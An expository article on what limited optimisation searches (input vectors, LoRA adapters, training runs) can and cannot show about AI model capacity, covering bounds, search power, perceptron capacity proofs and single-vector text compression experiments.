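# What small optimisation experiments show about AI models: existence results, capacity and limited budgets

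## What a limited search can and cannot show

Researchers often study an AI model by optimising something small that they attach to it, such as an input vector, extra weights or the wording of a prompt. An algorithm adjusts the attachment for a limited time, and the researchers report the best result. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, for example, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found single input vectors from which a language model reproduced passages of over a thousand words. Each search took at most 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

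These small experiments support large claims about how much a model can store and which abilities it has, but their results are difficult to interpret. Finding a vector that works proves that such vectors exist. If the search finds none, either no such vector exists or the search missed it.

### The parts of an optimisation experiment

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A model's predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. Most current language models are transformers, in which each position in the text can use information from earlier positions.

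Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a given text. A token to which the model gave probability p adds −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, one with probability 1/1,024 adds 10, and one predicted with certainty adds none. The sum over all tokens is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions.

Gradient descent is the usual method for lowering such an error. It calculates which way to change each adjustable number to reduce the error, moves all the numbers slightly that way, and repeats. Each repetition is a step, and the learning rate sets how far the numbers move. The starting values usually come from a random number generator. The random seed determines the generator's output, so researchers can repeat an experiment from different starting values by changing the seed. Kuratov and colleagues allowed 5,000 steps per text at a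 learning rate of 0.01.

Their language model was frozen, which means that its own weights stayed fixed while gradient descent changed only the vector. A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) is another attachment for a frozen model. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, give the standard formula. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the adapted weights are

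W′ = W + (α/r)·BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scale. Only A and B change in training. With r = 1 and a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that means 8,192 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million.

The optimisation budget consists of the steps, restarts, settings tried, data and compute used in the search. The choice of settings can matter as much as the number of steps. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA averaged 54.22 on one set of classification tasks at a learning rate of 0.000001, and 90.75 at 0.0005. Testing only the lower rate would have made the method look much weaker.

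### Which way the inequality points

Many of the quantities that interest researchers are maxima: the most text a vector can store, or the most tasks a model can solve. Write R(B) for the result after a budget B, and R\* for the best result the same procedure would ever reach. Capacity, C, is the most the system could do under the best possible setting of its adjustable numbers, whether or not any known procedure finds that setting. U is a ceiling that somebody has proved. Then

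R(B) ≤ R\* ≤ C ≤ U.

More budget can raise R(B) towards R\*, and a better procedure can raise R\* towards C, but neither changes C. A search result therefore gives a lower bound on capacity, while an upper bound requires a proof.

In the single-vector experiment, the largest vectors consisted of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A token from the Llama vocabulary carries up to about 17 bits, so such a vector cannot encode arbitrary sequences of more than about 3,860 tokens. On texts made of random words, the search reached 792 tokens. For text without patterns that the model can exploit, the capacity could lie almost anywhere between those two figures.

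For a minimum, the direction reverses. Suppose the question is how few trained numbers a model needs to reach some score. Each working solution shows that the minimum is no larger than the number it used, so a found solution now gives an upper bound:

proven floor ≤ true minimum ≤ smallest number the procedure would ever manage with ≤ smallest number found within the budget.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used a version of LoRA with only 13 trainable numbers. They trained those numbers on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, rose from 76% to 91%. This model therefore needs at most 13 trained parameters to reach 91%, and a better search might find a solution with fewer. A second set of results in the same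 paper puts the untrained model at 88.2%, a figure from another team's evaluation. The bound of 13 still holds, but measured from that baseline the improvement is about 3 points instead of 15.

A bound of this sort also applies only to the kind of system in which someone found the solution. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) presents a network of 321 parameters that multiplies integers without error, even when they are 683 times longer than those it was trained on. The network is a cellular automaton, which applies the same local rule at every position. The result shows that 321 parameters are enough for some network to multiply, but it sets no such bound for transformers, which failed in the same paper with the numbers laid out in the same way.

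### Three claims that look alike

To show that something is possible, a search only has to find one example that other people can check. The budget and method don't matter, since a lucky guess would do as well. For example, if a search finds a vector that makes a frozen model reproduce a text, anyone with the vector and the model can run them together and compare the output with the original. If the score is noisy, the best of a hundred scores is partly luck, so the winning solution needs to be measured again on fresh data.

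A claim that a procedure reaches a certain result at a given budget needs a full account of the budget and more than one seed. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained the same small network on multiplication with three seeds and got 89%, 80% and 78%. If the claim compares two procedures, both also need to be tuned equally carefully. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods under one protocol with a wide search over settings. Plain LoRA often matched or beat the methods meant to improve on it, and the study traced their apparent advances to badly chosen learning rates.

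A claim that nothing beyond X is possible needs an argument that covers every setting, including those no search has tried. A counting argument can do this, and so can an exhaustive check when there are few enough possibilities, but a run of gradient descent cannot, however long it lasts.

Kulkarni and colleagues show that a search can miss better settings within its reach. They compared two ways of setting adapters with a handful of trainable numbers. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to each problem and favours those that beat the group's average. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. They confined Bayesian optimisation to roughly the region that GRPO could have reached with its own learning rate and number of steps. With two trainable numbers on Qwen2.5-7B, and both methods training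 on the same objective, Bayesian optimisation finished 4.9 points ahead of GRPO on GSM8K. On three other base models, from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, the gap was 0.2 points or less. Without this comparison, a reader could easily have mistaken GRPO's score on the Qwen model for the limit of a two-number adapter.

The 13-parameter experiment is similar. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, and accuracy reached 83%. Reinforcement learning had already found values for 13 numbers that gave 91% accuracy. The shortfall therefore comes from the training method, since the adapter can represent the better solution.

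Published papers do confuse these claims. Kuratov and colleagues demonstrated that highly compressed vectors exist, but they also write that they establish upper bounds on compression rates, which a search cannot do. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They caution that they measure only a lower bound on model capacity, because gradient descent may miss the best solution, but later describe the same work as the first to measure a "clear upper-bound". Part of the confusion comes from the word "capacity", which the paper formally defines as the most that a given learning algorithm memorises from any dataset. This is R\* in the notation above, and it can be well below C.

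The distinction matters in safety testing, where a developer may search for a dangerous ability and fail to find it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating such results as lower bounds on a model's abilities and keeping conservative safety margins, because an unknown prompting technique might reveal greater ability.

### When a failed search is evidence

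A failed search can be good evidence that there is nothing to find, though it cannot prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on search power, the probability that the search succeeds when there is something to find. The idea comes from statistical power, which *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate school* defines as the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis (usually the assumption of no effect) when it is false.

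Suppose that earlier evidence gives a 0.5 chance that a model has some ability, and picture 1,000 such models, 500 with the ability and 500 without. A search with power 0.9 misses 50 of the models that have it and comes back empty from all 500 that lack it. Of the 550 failures, 50 are misses, so the chance that the ability is present after a failed search is 50/550, or 0.09. A search with power 0.3 misses 350, and the chance is 350/850, or 0.41. In general, with prior probability p and search power s, Bayes' rule gives

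P(present | search failed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

The formula assumes that the search never reports a find where there is nothing. The starting probability matters a good deal:

| Probability before the search | After failure, power 0.3 | After failure, power 0.9 | After failure, power 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

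In odds form, the same rule is that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how probable the data are under the two hypotheses (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists). For a failed search, the Bayes factor in favour of absence is 1/(1 − s), which is 10 at power s = 0.9 but only 1.4 at s = 0.3. Halsey cites a rule of thumb that a factor of 3 is moderate evidence and 10 is strong. By that standard, a failed search is at least moderate evidence of absence only if its power is two thirds or more.

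All of this requires a value for s, and a wrong value can have serious consequences. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe applying Bayes' rule to 75,000 possible positions of the wreck after two years of failed searches. In one of those searches, ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders. The analysts put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 0.8 and the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the search had a power of 0.92. If they survived or failed together, it had a power of 0.72. A weighted average gave 0.77, so positions near the ships' tracks kept 23% of their earlier weight before rescaling.

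The wreck lay in the area that the ships had covered. Both beacons had apparently failed, so that search had almost no chance of finding it. The analysts doubted the beacons and drew a second map assuming neither had worked. On that map, the wreck lay in a region of high probability. A new search in 2011 found it within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would have missed it if they had ruled out the area as already searched.

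The sonar searches of the seabed picked up objects as small as oil drums, which was direct evidence that the equipment worked. The beacon search had only an estimate from earlier crashes. Optimisation experiments can get direct evidence from positive controls, which are cases known to contain what the experiment is meant to find.

The beacons also show why repeating a search may add little power. Three independent searches with power 0.3 have a combined power of about 0.66. But if three restarts share an unsuitable learning rate, they may all fail whenever one fails, which leaves their combined power near 0.3.

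### Convergence does not settle the matter

Researchers sometimes defend a negative result by saying that training had converged, meaning that more of the same optimisation barely changed the result. This rules out too few steps as the explanation, but the optimiser may still have settled on a poor solution.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without writing out any working. Accuracy levelled off at about 1% after 13 epochs (passes through the training data) and was no higher after 60. A 12-layer model did no better. The network had learned the lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, but the error on the four digits in between stopped falling. The network was in a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve even though better ones exist.

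The same architecture reached 100% when training began with the intermediate steps written out and then removed them a few at a time. It reached 99% when the team instead added a second training target, a running sum at each digit. The transformer therefore had enough capacity for the task, but under ordinary training the optimiser could not find a solution that existed. Without these two results, it would have been reasonable to conclude that such a small transformer cannot do the task.

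Satariyan and colleagues got a similar jump on the same task by changing the input. Their six-layer network reached 1% with the digits run together and 89%, in the best of three runs, with a space between them. Without spaces, the middle digits never converged, even over 200,000 steps, twice the length of the successful runs. The researchers ran that format only once, but a bad seed is an unlikely explanation because the weakest run with spaces still reached 78%. A more serious problem is that the spaces give the network extra positions in which to compute, so they may raise its capacity as well as its trainability. Bai and colleagues' comparison separates the two better, because the architecture and the final task stayed the same and only the training changed.

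## Counting arguments, constructions and proofs

The simplest way to prove an upper limit on what a model can store is to count the possible settings of its weights. A model with N parameters of b bits each has 2^(N·b) settings, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. A random string of M bits has 2^M possible values. A model that can store any of them needs a different setting for each, so M can be at most N·b.

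Even if the string is only 10 bits longer than N·b, at most one string in 1,024 has a setting that reproduces it, however good the training method. This argument applies when the string is random and the rest of the model does not depend on it. The limit therefore does not apply to a poem that a frozen model has already memorised. A few words of prompt can reproduce the poem because it is stored in the frozen weights.

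Real networks usually fall far short of N·b. One reason is that different settings can give identical answers. Renumbering the 1,000 neurons of a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's answers. This wastes about 8,500 bits, a small fraction of the 16 million bits in a 1,000 by 1,000 table of 16-bit weights. The last digits of each weight waste more, since they rarely affect which answer scores highest. Measurements of trained language models give only a few bits per parameter. Weak training could explain such a low figure, but for the simplest network, the exact capacity is known.

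### Two patterns per weight

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. Suppose someone picks P input patterns at random and labels each one yes or no by tossing a coin. Storing the patterns means finding weights that produce the correct label for all P of them.

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2^P possible labellings a perceptron can produce. As long as the patterns have no special alignment, the number is

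2 · [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Dividing by 2^P gives the probability that a random labelling can be stored. It equals the chance that P − 1 coin tosses give fewer than N heads, which is exactly one half when P = 2N. The change around that point is sharp. With 100 weights, the probability is about 93% for 180 patterns and 9% for 220. With 1,000 weights, success is almost certain for 1,800 patterns, and the probability is about 1 in 100,000 for 2,200.

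The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 by calculating what fraction of all possible weight vectors store the patterns, and finding the number of patterns per weight at which that fraction falls to zero. Her method also covers storage with a safety margin. If every weighted sum must clear zero by one standard deviation of a typical sum, the capacity falls from 2 patterns per weight to about 0.52.

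Each label is one bit, so the perceptron stores at most 2 bits per weight, however precise the weights are. The counting argument gives a looser bound of 16 bits for a 16-bit weight, and no bound for a weight of unlimited precision.

Whenever this perceptron has weights that work, linear programming, a standard and efficient method, will also find them. This works because the weight vectors that work form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

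### Solutions that exist but are hard to find

If every weight must instead be +1 or −1, counting gives a ceiling of one pattern per weight. In 1989, the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated that the actual limit is lower, at about 0.833 patterns per weight.

The difference comes from averaging over sets of patterns. A given choice of N weights classifies P random patterns correctly with probability 2^(−P), so the average number of solutions is 2^(N−P). At 0.9 patterns per weight, almost every set of patterns has no solution. The average is still 2^(0.1N), which is huge when N is large, but only because a few exceptional sets have an enormous number of solutions.

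Krauth and Mézard's method was not rigorous, and a proof took more than three decades. Kim and Roche, and independently Talagrand, proved an upper bound of 0.996 on the capacity in the late 1990s, according to *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024), which lowers the bound to 0.847. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, had already shown that solutions exist below 0.833, and Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, showed that none exist above it. Each proof assumed that a certain explicit function has its maximum where numerical calculations indicated. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, proved both assumptions using interval arithmetic, which tracks every rounding error so that a computed inequality counts as a proof. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

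The best available algorithms stop finding solutions earlier, at 0.75 to 0.77 patterns per weight, according to *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025). *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) repeats the figure. The proven guarantees for efficient algorithms are much weaker. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, cite as one of the best a method by Jo and Lee that is proven to succeed up to 0.327 patterns per weight.

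Jo and Lee's method is an online algorithm. It goes through the weights one at a time, looks at the inputs that each weight would multiply, and fixes the sign for good. Jo and Lee also located the limit for every algorithm of this kind:

| Perceptron with weights of +1 or −1 | Patterns per weight |
|---|---|
| Ceiling from counting | 1 |
| Capacity | 0.833 |
| Best algorithms in practice | 0.75–0.77 |
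| Limit for online algorithms | between 0.327 and 0.367 |

In the notation R(B) ≤ R\* ≤ C ≤ U, the capacity C is 0.833 and the counting ceiling U is 1. For online algorithms, R\* is at most 0.367, even with unlimited computing time before fixing each sign. A larger budget therefore cannot close the gap between R\* and C, but a procedure that can revise its earlier choices reaches a value more than twice as high.

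The arrangement of the solutions helps to explain the difficulty. At every load, almost all solutions are isolated, meaning that a fixed fraction of all the weights must change sign to get from one to any other. A search that improves its weights gradually has nothing to guide it towards such a solution. Li and Schoenbach proved that the chance of an online algorithm ending at an isolated solution goes to zero as the perceptron grows. Once such an algorithm has fixed most of the signs, at most one choice of the remaining signs gives an isolated solution, so it would have to get each of them right without seeing the inputs still to come.

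Algorithms succeed at light loads, so they must be finding a different kind of solution. The leading explanation is that a tiny minority of solutions form large connected clusters, and efficient algorithms end up in them. Abbe, Li and Sly proved that such a cluster exists when the load is light. If this explanation is right, the solutions a search finds are not typical, and their number and location are a poor guide to how many others exist.

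Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm must stop short of 0.833. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) leaves open the possibility that further work on algorithms could close the gap. The hardness proofs cover particular classes of algorithm, such as online algorithms, and gradient descent on a large network does not obviously belong to any of them.

### Constructions and the precision they need

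Exact capacities are rarely known for networks with more than one neuron. Mathematicians instead prove that a network of a certain size can memorise any P data points, usually by writing down a recipe for the weights. Each recipe gives an upper bound on the minimum number of parameters needed.

Eric Baum's 1988 construction uses neurons to classify P points in d dimensions, each labelled yes or no, provided that no flat surface of dimension d − 1 passes through more than d of them. It divides the points with the rarer label into groups of d. Each group lies on a flat surface that misses all the other points, so two neurons, one for each side of a thin slab around the surface, can detect exactly that group. This takes about P/d neurons with d weights each, or roughly one weight per point. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, about 100 neurons are enough.

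The slab must be thinner than the distance to the nearest other point, so the weights must be very precise when the points are crowded.

Later constructions used far fewer parameters. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019) showed that two hidden layers with on the order of √P neurons can memorise most sets of P points, although there are still about P connections between those layers. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) reduced the number of parameters to about √P, apart from a logarithmic factor. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved a similar result for transformers that read P sequences and predict one label for each, and the number of parameters needed barely depends on the length of the sequences.

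These results require a minimum distance between different inputs. Sontag proved in 1997 that at least (P − 1)/2 parameters are necessary without this requirement. With it, √P parameters is close to the minimum, because a network of W parameters built from ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) can produce every labelling of a set of points only if the set has at most on the order of W² points. That limit holds even if the weights have unlimited precision.

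Fitting P labels with √P parameters is consistent with the counting ceiling because the digits of each parameter hold the extra information. A million yes/no labels are a million bits, so a network with 1,000 parameters needs an average of at least 1,000 bits per parameter. With 16-bit weights, counting alone requires at least 62,500 parameters. For this reason, Kajitsuka and Sato count the bits per parameter as well as the parameters. They point out that earlier papers on single-layer transformers either assume infinite precision or ignore the bit count.

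Vardi and colleagues' construction writes the labels of many points one after another into the binary digits of a single number, and later layers read out the digit for the current input. Ordinary training usually uses 16 or 32 bits per weight, which is too few to represent such a number. More bits alone would not make it learnable. To read the 500th binary digit of a number between 0 and 1, a network has to compute a function that switches between 0 and 1 about 2^500 times over that range. The slope at any one point therefore gives gradient descent no useful information about where the right value lies. These theorems show what is possible for networks as mathematical objects, but much less about networks that people train.

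### Writing the weights by hand

A more practical test is whether people can write down weights of ordinary precision that store as many facts as trained weights do. In July 2026, researchers posed this as a public challenge. The rules forbid gradient descent and any other general-purpose optimiser, so that a successful recipe would amount to an explanation of how the facts are stored.

Each fact is a pair of tokens with a label, such as "token 12 followed by token 40 gives label 7". The pairs and labels are random, so the network can only memorise them. The network has one hidden layer. Each token contributes one number to every hidden neuron, taken from one table if the token comes first and from another if it comes second. A neuron adds its two numbers and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network's answer is the label with the highest weighted sum of neuron outputs.

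The team used binary search to find how many facts a network could learn. They tried one number of facts, went higher after a success and lower after a failure, and closed in on the largest number that worked. When training is unreliable, one unlucky failure rules out every larger number for the rest of the search. In their comparison of architectures, the team therefore trained 11 copies from different random starting weights at each step. Their main analysis counted a step as a success if any copy learned every fact, and they ran each binary search four times.

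Their own construction gives each label a set of neurons, which may overlap with the sets of other labels. It sets the token numbers to −1, 0 or 1 so that every neuron in a label's set outputs zero on all facts with that label. Those neurons have negative weights into the label's score. The correct label therefore scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores below zero unless all its neurons also output zero.

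At 90% accuracy, the hand-coded networks stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than trained ones. The capacity of both grew at nearly the same rate, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. When the team kept the hand-coded token numbers and trained only the output weights, the gap shrank to about 3.5 times. This hybrid's gap stayed at about 3.5 times when every fact had to be correct, but the fully hand-coded networks then stored about 27 times fewer facts than trained ones at one size, and the gap widened as the networks grew.

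None of these ratios measures the distance to capacity. Training in this comparison was also limited to 5,000 passes through the facts, and it stopped sooner if accuracy had not improved for 100 passes. The trained networks' score measures how much they stored within that limit, and their capacity could be higher.

If the hidden layer has one more neuron than there are tokens, a different construction stores every possible pair with perfect accuracy. The extra neuron is always on. The first token switches off all but one of the other neurons, and the second sets the remaining neuron's value to a number that encodes the label. The extra neuron supplies the thresholds for decoding that number. The team doubted that training would produce this solution, and the main challenge uses smaller hidden layers, where the construction does not work.

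While choosing the architecture, the team also found a clear failure of optimisation. They compared two ways of combining the tokens in a small transformer. In learned attention, training sets the weight of each token, and in uniform attention all tokens have equal weight. A network with learned attention can always reproduce uniform attention by setting the relevant parameters to zero, so its capacity is at least as high. Yet in nearly every configuration it learned fewer facts than a network with uniform attention, which stored up to 39% more.

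The team attributed this to trainability, and there is little room for another explanation. If uniform attention stores 39% more facts in some configuration, learned attention could have stored at least as many, but the training runs did not reach that solution. Results with learned attention also varied the most between repeated runs. The two kinds of attention did equally well only in a stripped-down network with no hidden layer and no normalisation (a step that rescales activations).

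### Proofs about trained networks

Constructions use weights that somebody designed, but researchers can also prove things about networks that already exist. Testing such a network on samples only estimates how often it gives the right answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers over all possible inputs.

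Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. That makes 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run a network on all of them. Doing so proves each network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but it takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. The number of possible inputs also grows exponentially with their length, so the method is impractical for anything much larger.

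A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. The team examined the weights and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

From this they could show that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied inputs built from them. Checking only those simpler cases takes about four million times fewer operations. Still shorter proofs examine parts of the network separately and assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way. In total, the team tried 102 strategies, including these:

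| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the parts | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row. Another short proof strategy gave a lower bound on accuracy of only 0.0003%, although the networks are right more than 99.9% of the time. A low bound here reflects a weak proof, much as a low score in a search can reflect a weak optimiser.

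Much of the loss comes from small approximation errors that the explanation does not cover. Gross and colleagues replaced several tables of weights with simple, accurate approximations. But because the proof allowed for the worst way the errors could combine, its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in deeper networks, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors mostly cancel.

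Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of small network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends it from attention to a standard hidden layer, in networks that add numbers and keep the remainder. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but gave a bound of 0% for about half, although all 100 were almost perfectly accurate. The team found that many of the networks where the proof failed did not work the way their explanation described. In these cases the failed proof exposed a gap in the explanation, even though it gave no useful information about accuracy.

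Such proofs remain out of reach for language models, partly because people have had to write one by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activity in several layers of a model using one shared list of features. Its main experiments used a model of 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single hidden layer, but accumulated errors made them useless for the whole model. Far smaller networks are also difficult to explain fully. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as challenging test cases.

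*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves narrower guarantees for parts of larger models. Researchers often study a layer through a simpler network that approximates it. The paper bounds how much this approximation can differ from the real layer when words in a given sentence are replaced by synonyms. The analysis covers GPT-2 and other small language models, but treats one layer at a time because the verification software cannot yet handle a whole model.

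The method searches for bad inputs to get a lower bound on the largest error, and uses a verifier to prove an upper bound. Both bounds rose in the later layers of GPT-2, so the stand-ins fit worse there. If the upper bound alone had risen, the verifier's bound might just have become looser.

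## How much text one input vector can hold

Nobody can calculate a language model's storage capacity as Gardner did for the perceptron, so researchers estimate it by searching. The single-vector experiment by Kuratov and colleagues is a good test of this approach because the vector's size sets an exact upper limit, anyone can check a successful result, and other teams have since run different searches on the same models. Comparing the results shows how much of the original finding came from the models and how much from the search.

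### Fitting a text into a vector

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Kuratov and colleagues placed one extra vector m of the same size before a text with tokens t₁ to t_N, and used gradient descent to minimise the loss

L(m) = −Σᵢ log₂ P(tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

This is the cross-entropy of the text, in bits, given the vector. The search starts again from a random vector for each new text.

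In this formula the model always receives the true earlier tokens, even when it would have predicted them wrongly. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and all three of the paper's measures rely on it. Decoding capacity is the longest text length tested at which the model's top prediction is correct for more than 99% of the tokens. Token gain is the number of tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector, minus the number without it. Information gain is the drop in cross-entropy that the vector causes. If the vector raises the probability of a token from 1/8 to 1/2, that token contributes 2 bits.

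The team optimised the input for every model with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. A search stopped early if the model got every token right. For natural text, the team tried 50 texts at each of a fixed set of lengths from 64 to 3,072 tokens.

The experiments used old books, which the models had probably seen in training; fan fiction published after October 2024, which was too recent for them to have seen; and random words, which no model can predict. The models came mainly from the Llama 3 family and Pythia, an older family from the research group EleutherAI.

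| Model | Numbers in the vector | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Information gain, books (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 |

Results for fan fiction were almost the same as for books, so the models were not just reproducing texts memorised in training. More vectors held more text, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

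The information gain for Llama-3.1-8B was similar for all three kinds of text: 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. The model reproduced texts perfectly when their cross-entropy was below this level. For longer texts, the search reduced the cross-entropy by about the same number of bits and left the rest. Kuratov and colleagues concluded that each model has a fixed capacity per vector, measured in bits rather than tokens.

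### How close the result comes to the ceiling

The input vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, so it can hold at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. The measured gain of 4,866 bits is about 7% of the 65,536 bits, or about 1.2 bits for each number in the vector.

Kuratov and colleagues instead divide the token gain by the token ceiling, which gives 28% for Llama-3.1-8B on books. This overstates how much of the vector's capacity is used, because the ceiling allows almost 17 bits per token, while the book texts contained only about 3 bits per token for this model.

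They also report that the 8B model uses its vector more fully than the 3B model, and suggest that the number of parameters itself matters. But they list the 3B model's vectors as having 4,096 numbers, when the correct figure is 3,072, as given by Sastre and Rosá (2025) in *Memory Tokens*. With the correct length, the token gain on random words is 15%, 16% and 16% of the ceiling for the 1B, 3B and 8B models, so the difference disappears. Within the Llama family, the amount stored in this experiment was nearly proportional to the length of the vector.

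A failure at 2,048 tokens, the next length tested after 1,568, shows only that 5,000 steps at one learning rate did not find a suitable vector. The remaining 93% may therefore include capacity that the model could use. Kuratov and colleagues encourage the opposite reading when they describe their aim as exploring "the fundamental limits of compression" and write that their decoding capacity "provides an upper bound" on the length of text that a model can accurately reconstruct.

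One of the paper's own results suggests that the search sometimes stopped early. On Pythia-1.4B, the information gain was 793 bits for books but 1,108 bits for random words, so 793 bits was not a fixed limit on how much the vector could hold.

### Writing the text without help

An accuracy of 99% measured with teacher forcing can overstate how well a model reproduces a text from the vector alone. With teacher forcing, the model receives the correct token before it predicts the next one, even if its own prediction was wrong. When it has to write the whole text itself, it continues from its own errors, which can lead to more.

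*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and measured accuracy both with teacher forcing and in free generation. On 1,568-token texts, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly with teacher forcing, but only 0.4% matched in free generation, where the first two tokens were wrong for all 50 texts. The 1B and 3B models both scored 99.0% with teacher forcing and 0.2% in free generation.

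The paper also reports runs on the 8B model in which free generation averaged 40%. Teacher-forced accuracy in these runs was 99.96%, or less than one wrong token per text on average, compared with about 15 in the runs that scored 0.4%. The standard deviation was 49 percentage points, so the model probably reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all. The success of free generation depends on the last few errors, and a 99% threshold is too loose to distinguish these cases.

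Still, this only slightly weakens the 99% result as a claim about storage. A list of corrections stored with the vector would be enough to recover the exact text. Each correction needs about 11 bits for the position and 17 for the right token, so 15 corrections take about 420 bits, less than a tenth of the information gain. The low score in free generation shows that the model cannot reliably write out the text by itself, but most of the text can still be recovered from the vector.

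Tarasov and colleagues then changed the search so that it accepts no errors. They optimise a vector for the first token, and once the model predicts it correctly, they add the second token and continue from the current vector. They keep adding tokens one at a time until the search fails to fit a new token within 1,000 steps or has used 10,000 steps on the text. The score is the length of the longest opening passage that the model predicts with 100% accuracy under teacher forcing.

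In theory, this guarantees perfect free generation, because if the first token is right, the model predicts the second from a correct beginning, and so on to the end. The paper's main comparison accordingly lists free generation at 100%, but an appendix reports only 68% to 70% for Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B.

The cause is rounding. The search stops as soon as the right token has the highest score, however small its lead. The software adds numbers in a different order when it processes a whole text at once than when it produces one token at a time, and the resulting rounding differences are enough to put another token ahead.

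Requiring the right token to be at least seven times as probable as the next best fixes most of this, but the vector can then hold less text. With this requirement, Llama-3.1-8B reached 97% in free generation, and its average fell from 1,438 tokens to 1,251. Pythia-1.4B reached 100%, and its average fell from 430 to 352. Tarasov and colleagues prefer to make the two calculations match, which would not reduce the number of tokens.

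### The same vector with a different search

On Pythia-1.4B, the new method stored 430 tokens, compared with the 160 that Kuratov and colleagues had reported, and the information gain roughly doubled, from 793 to 1,639 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, both figures were slightly lower than before, at 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits.

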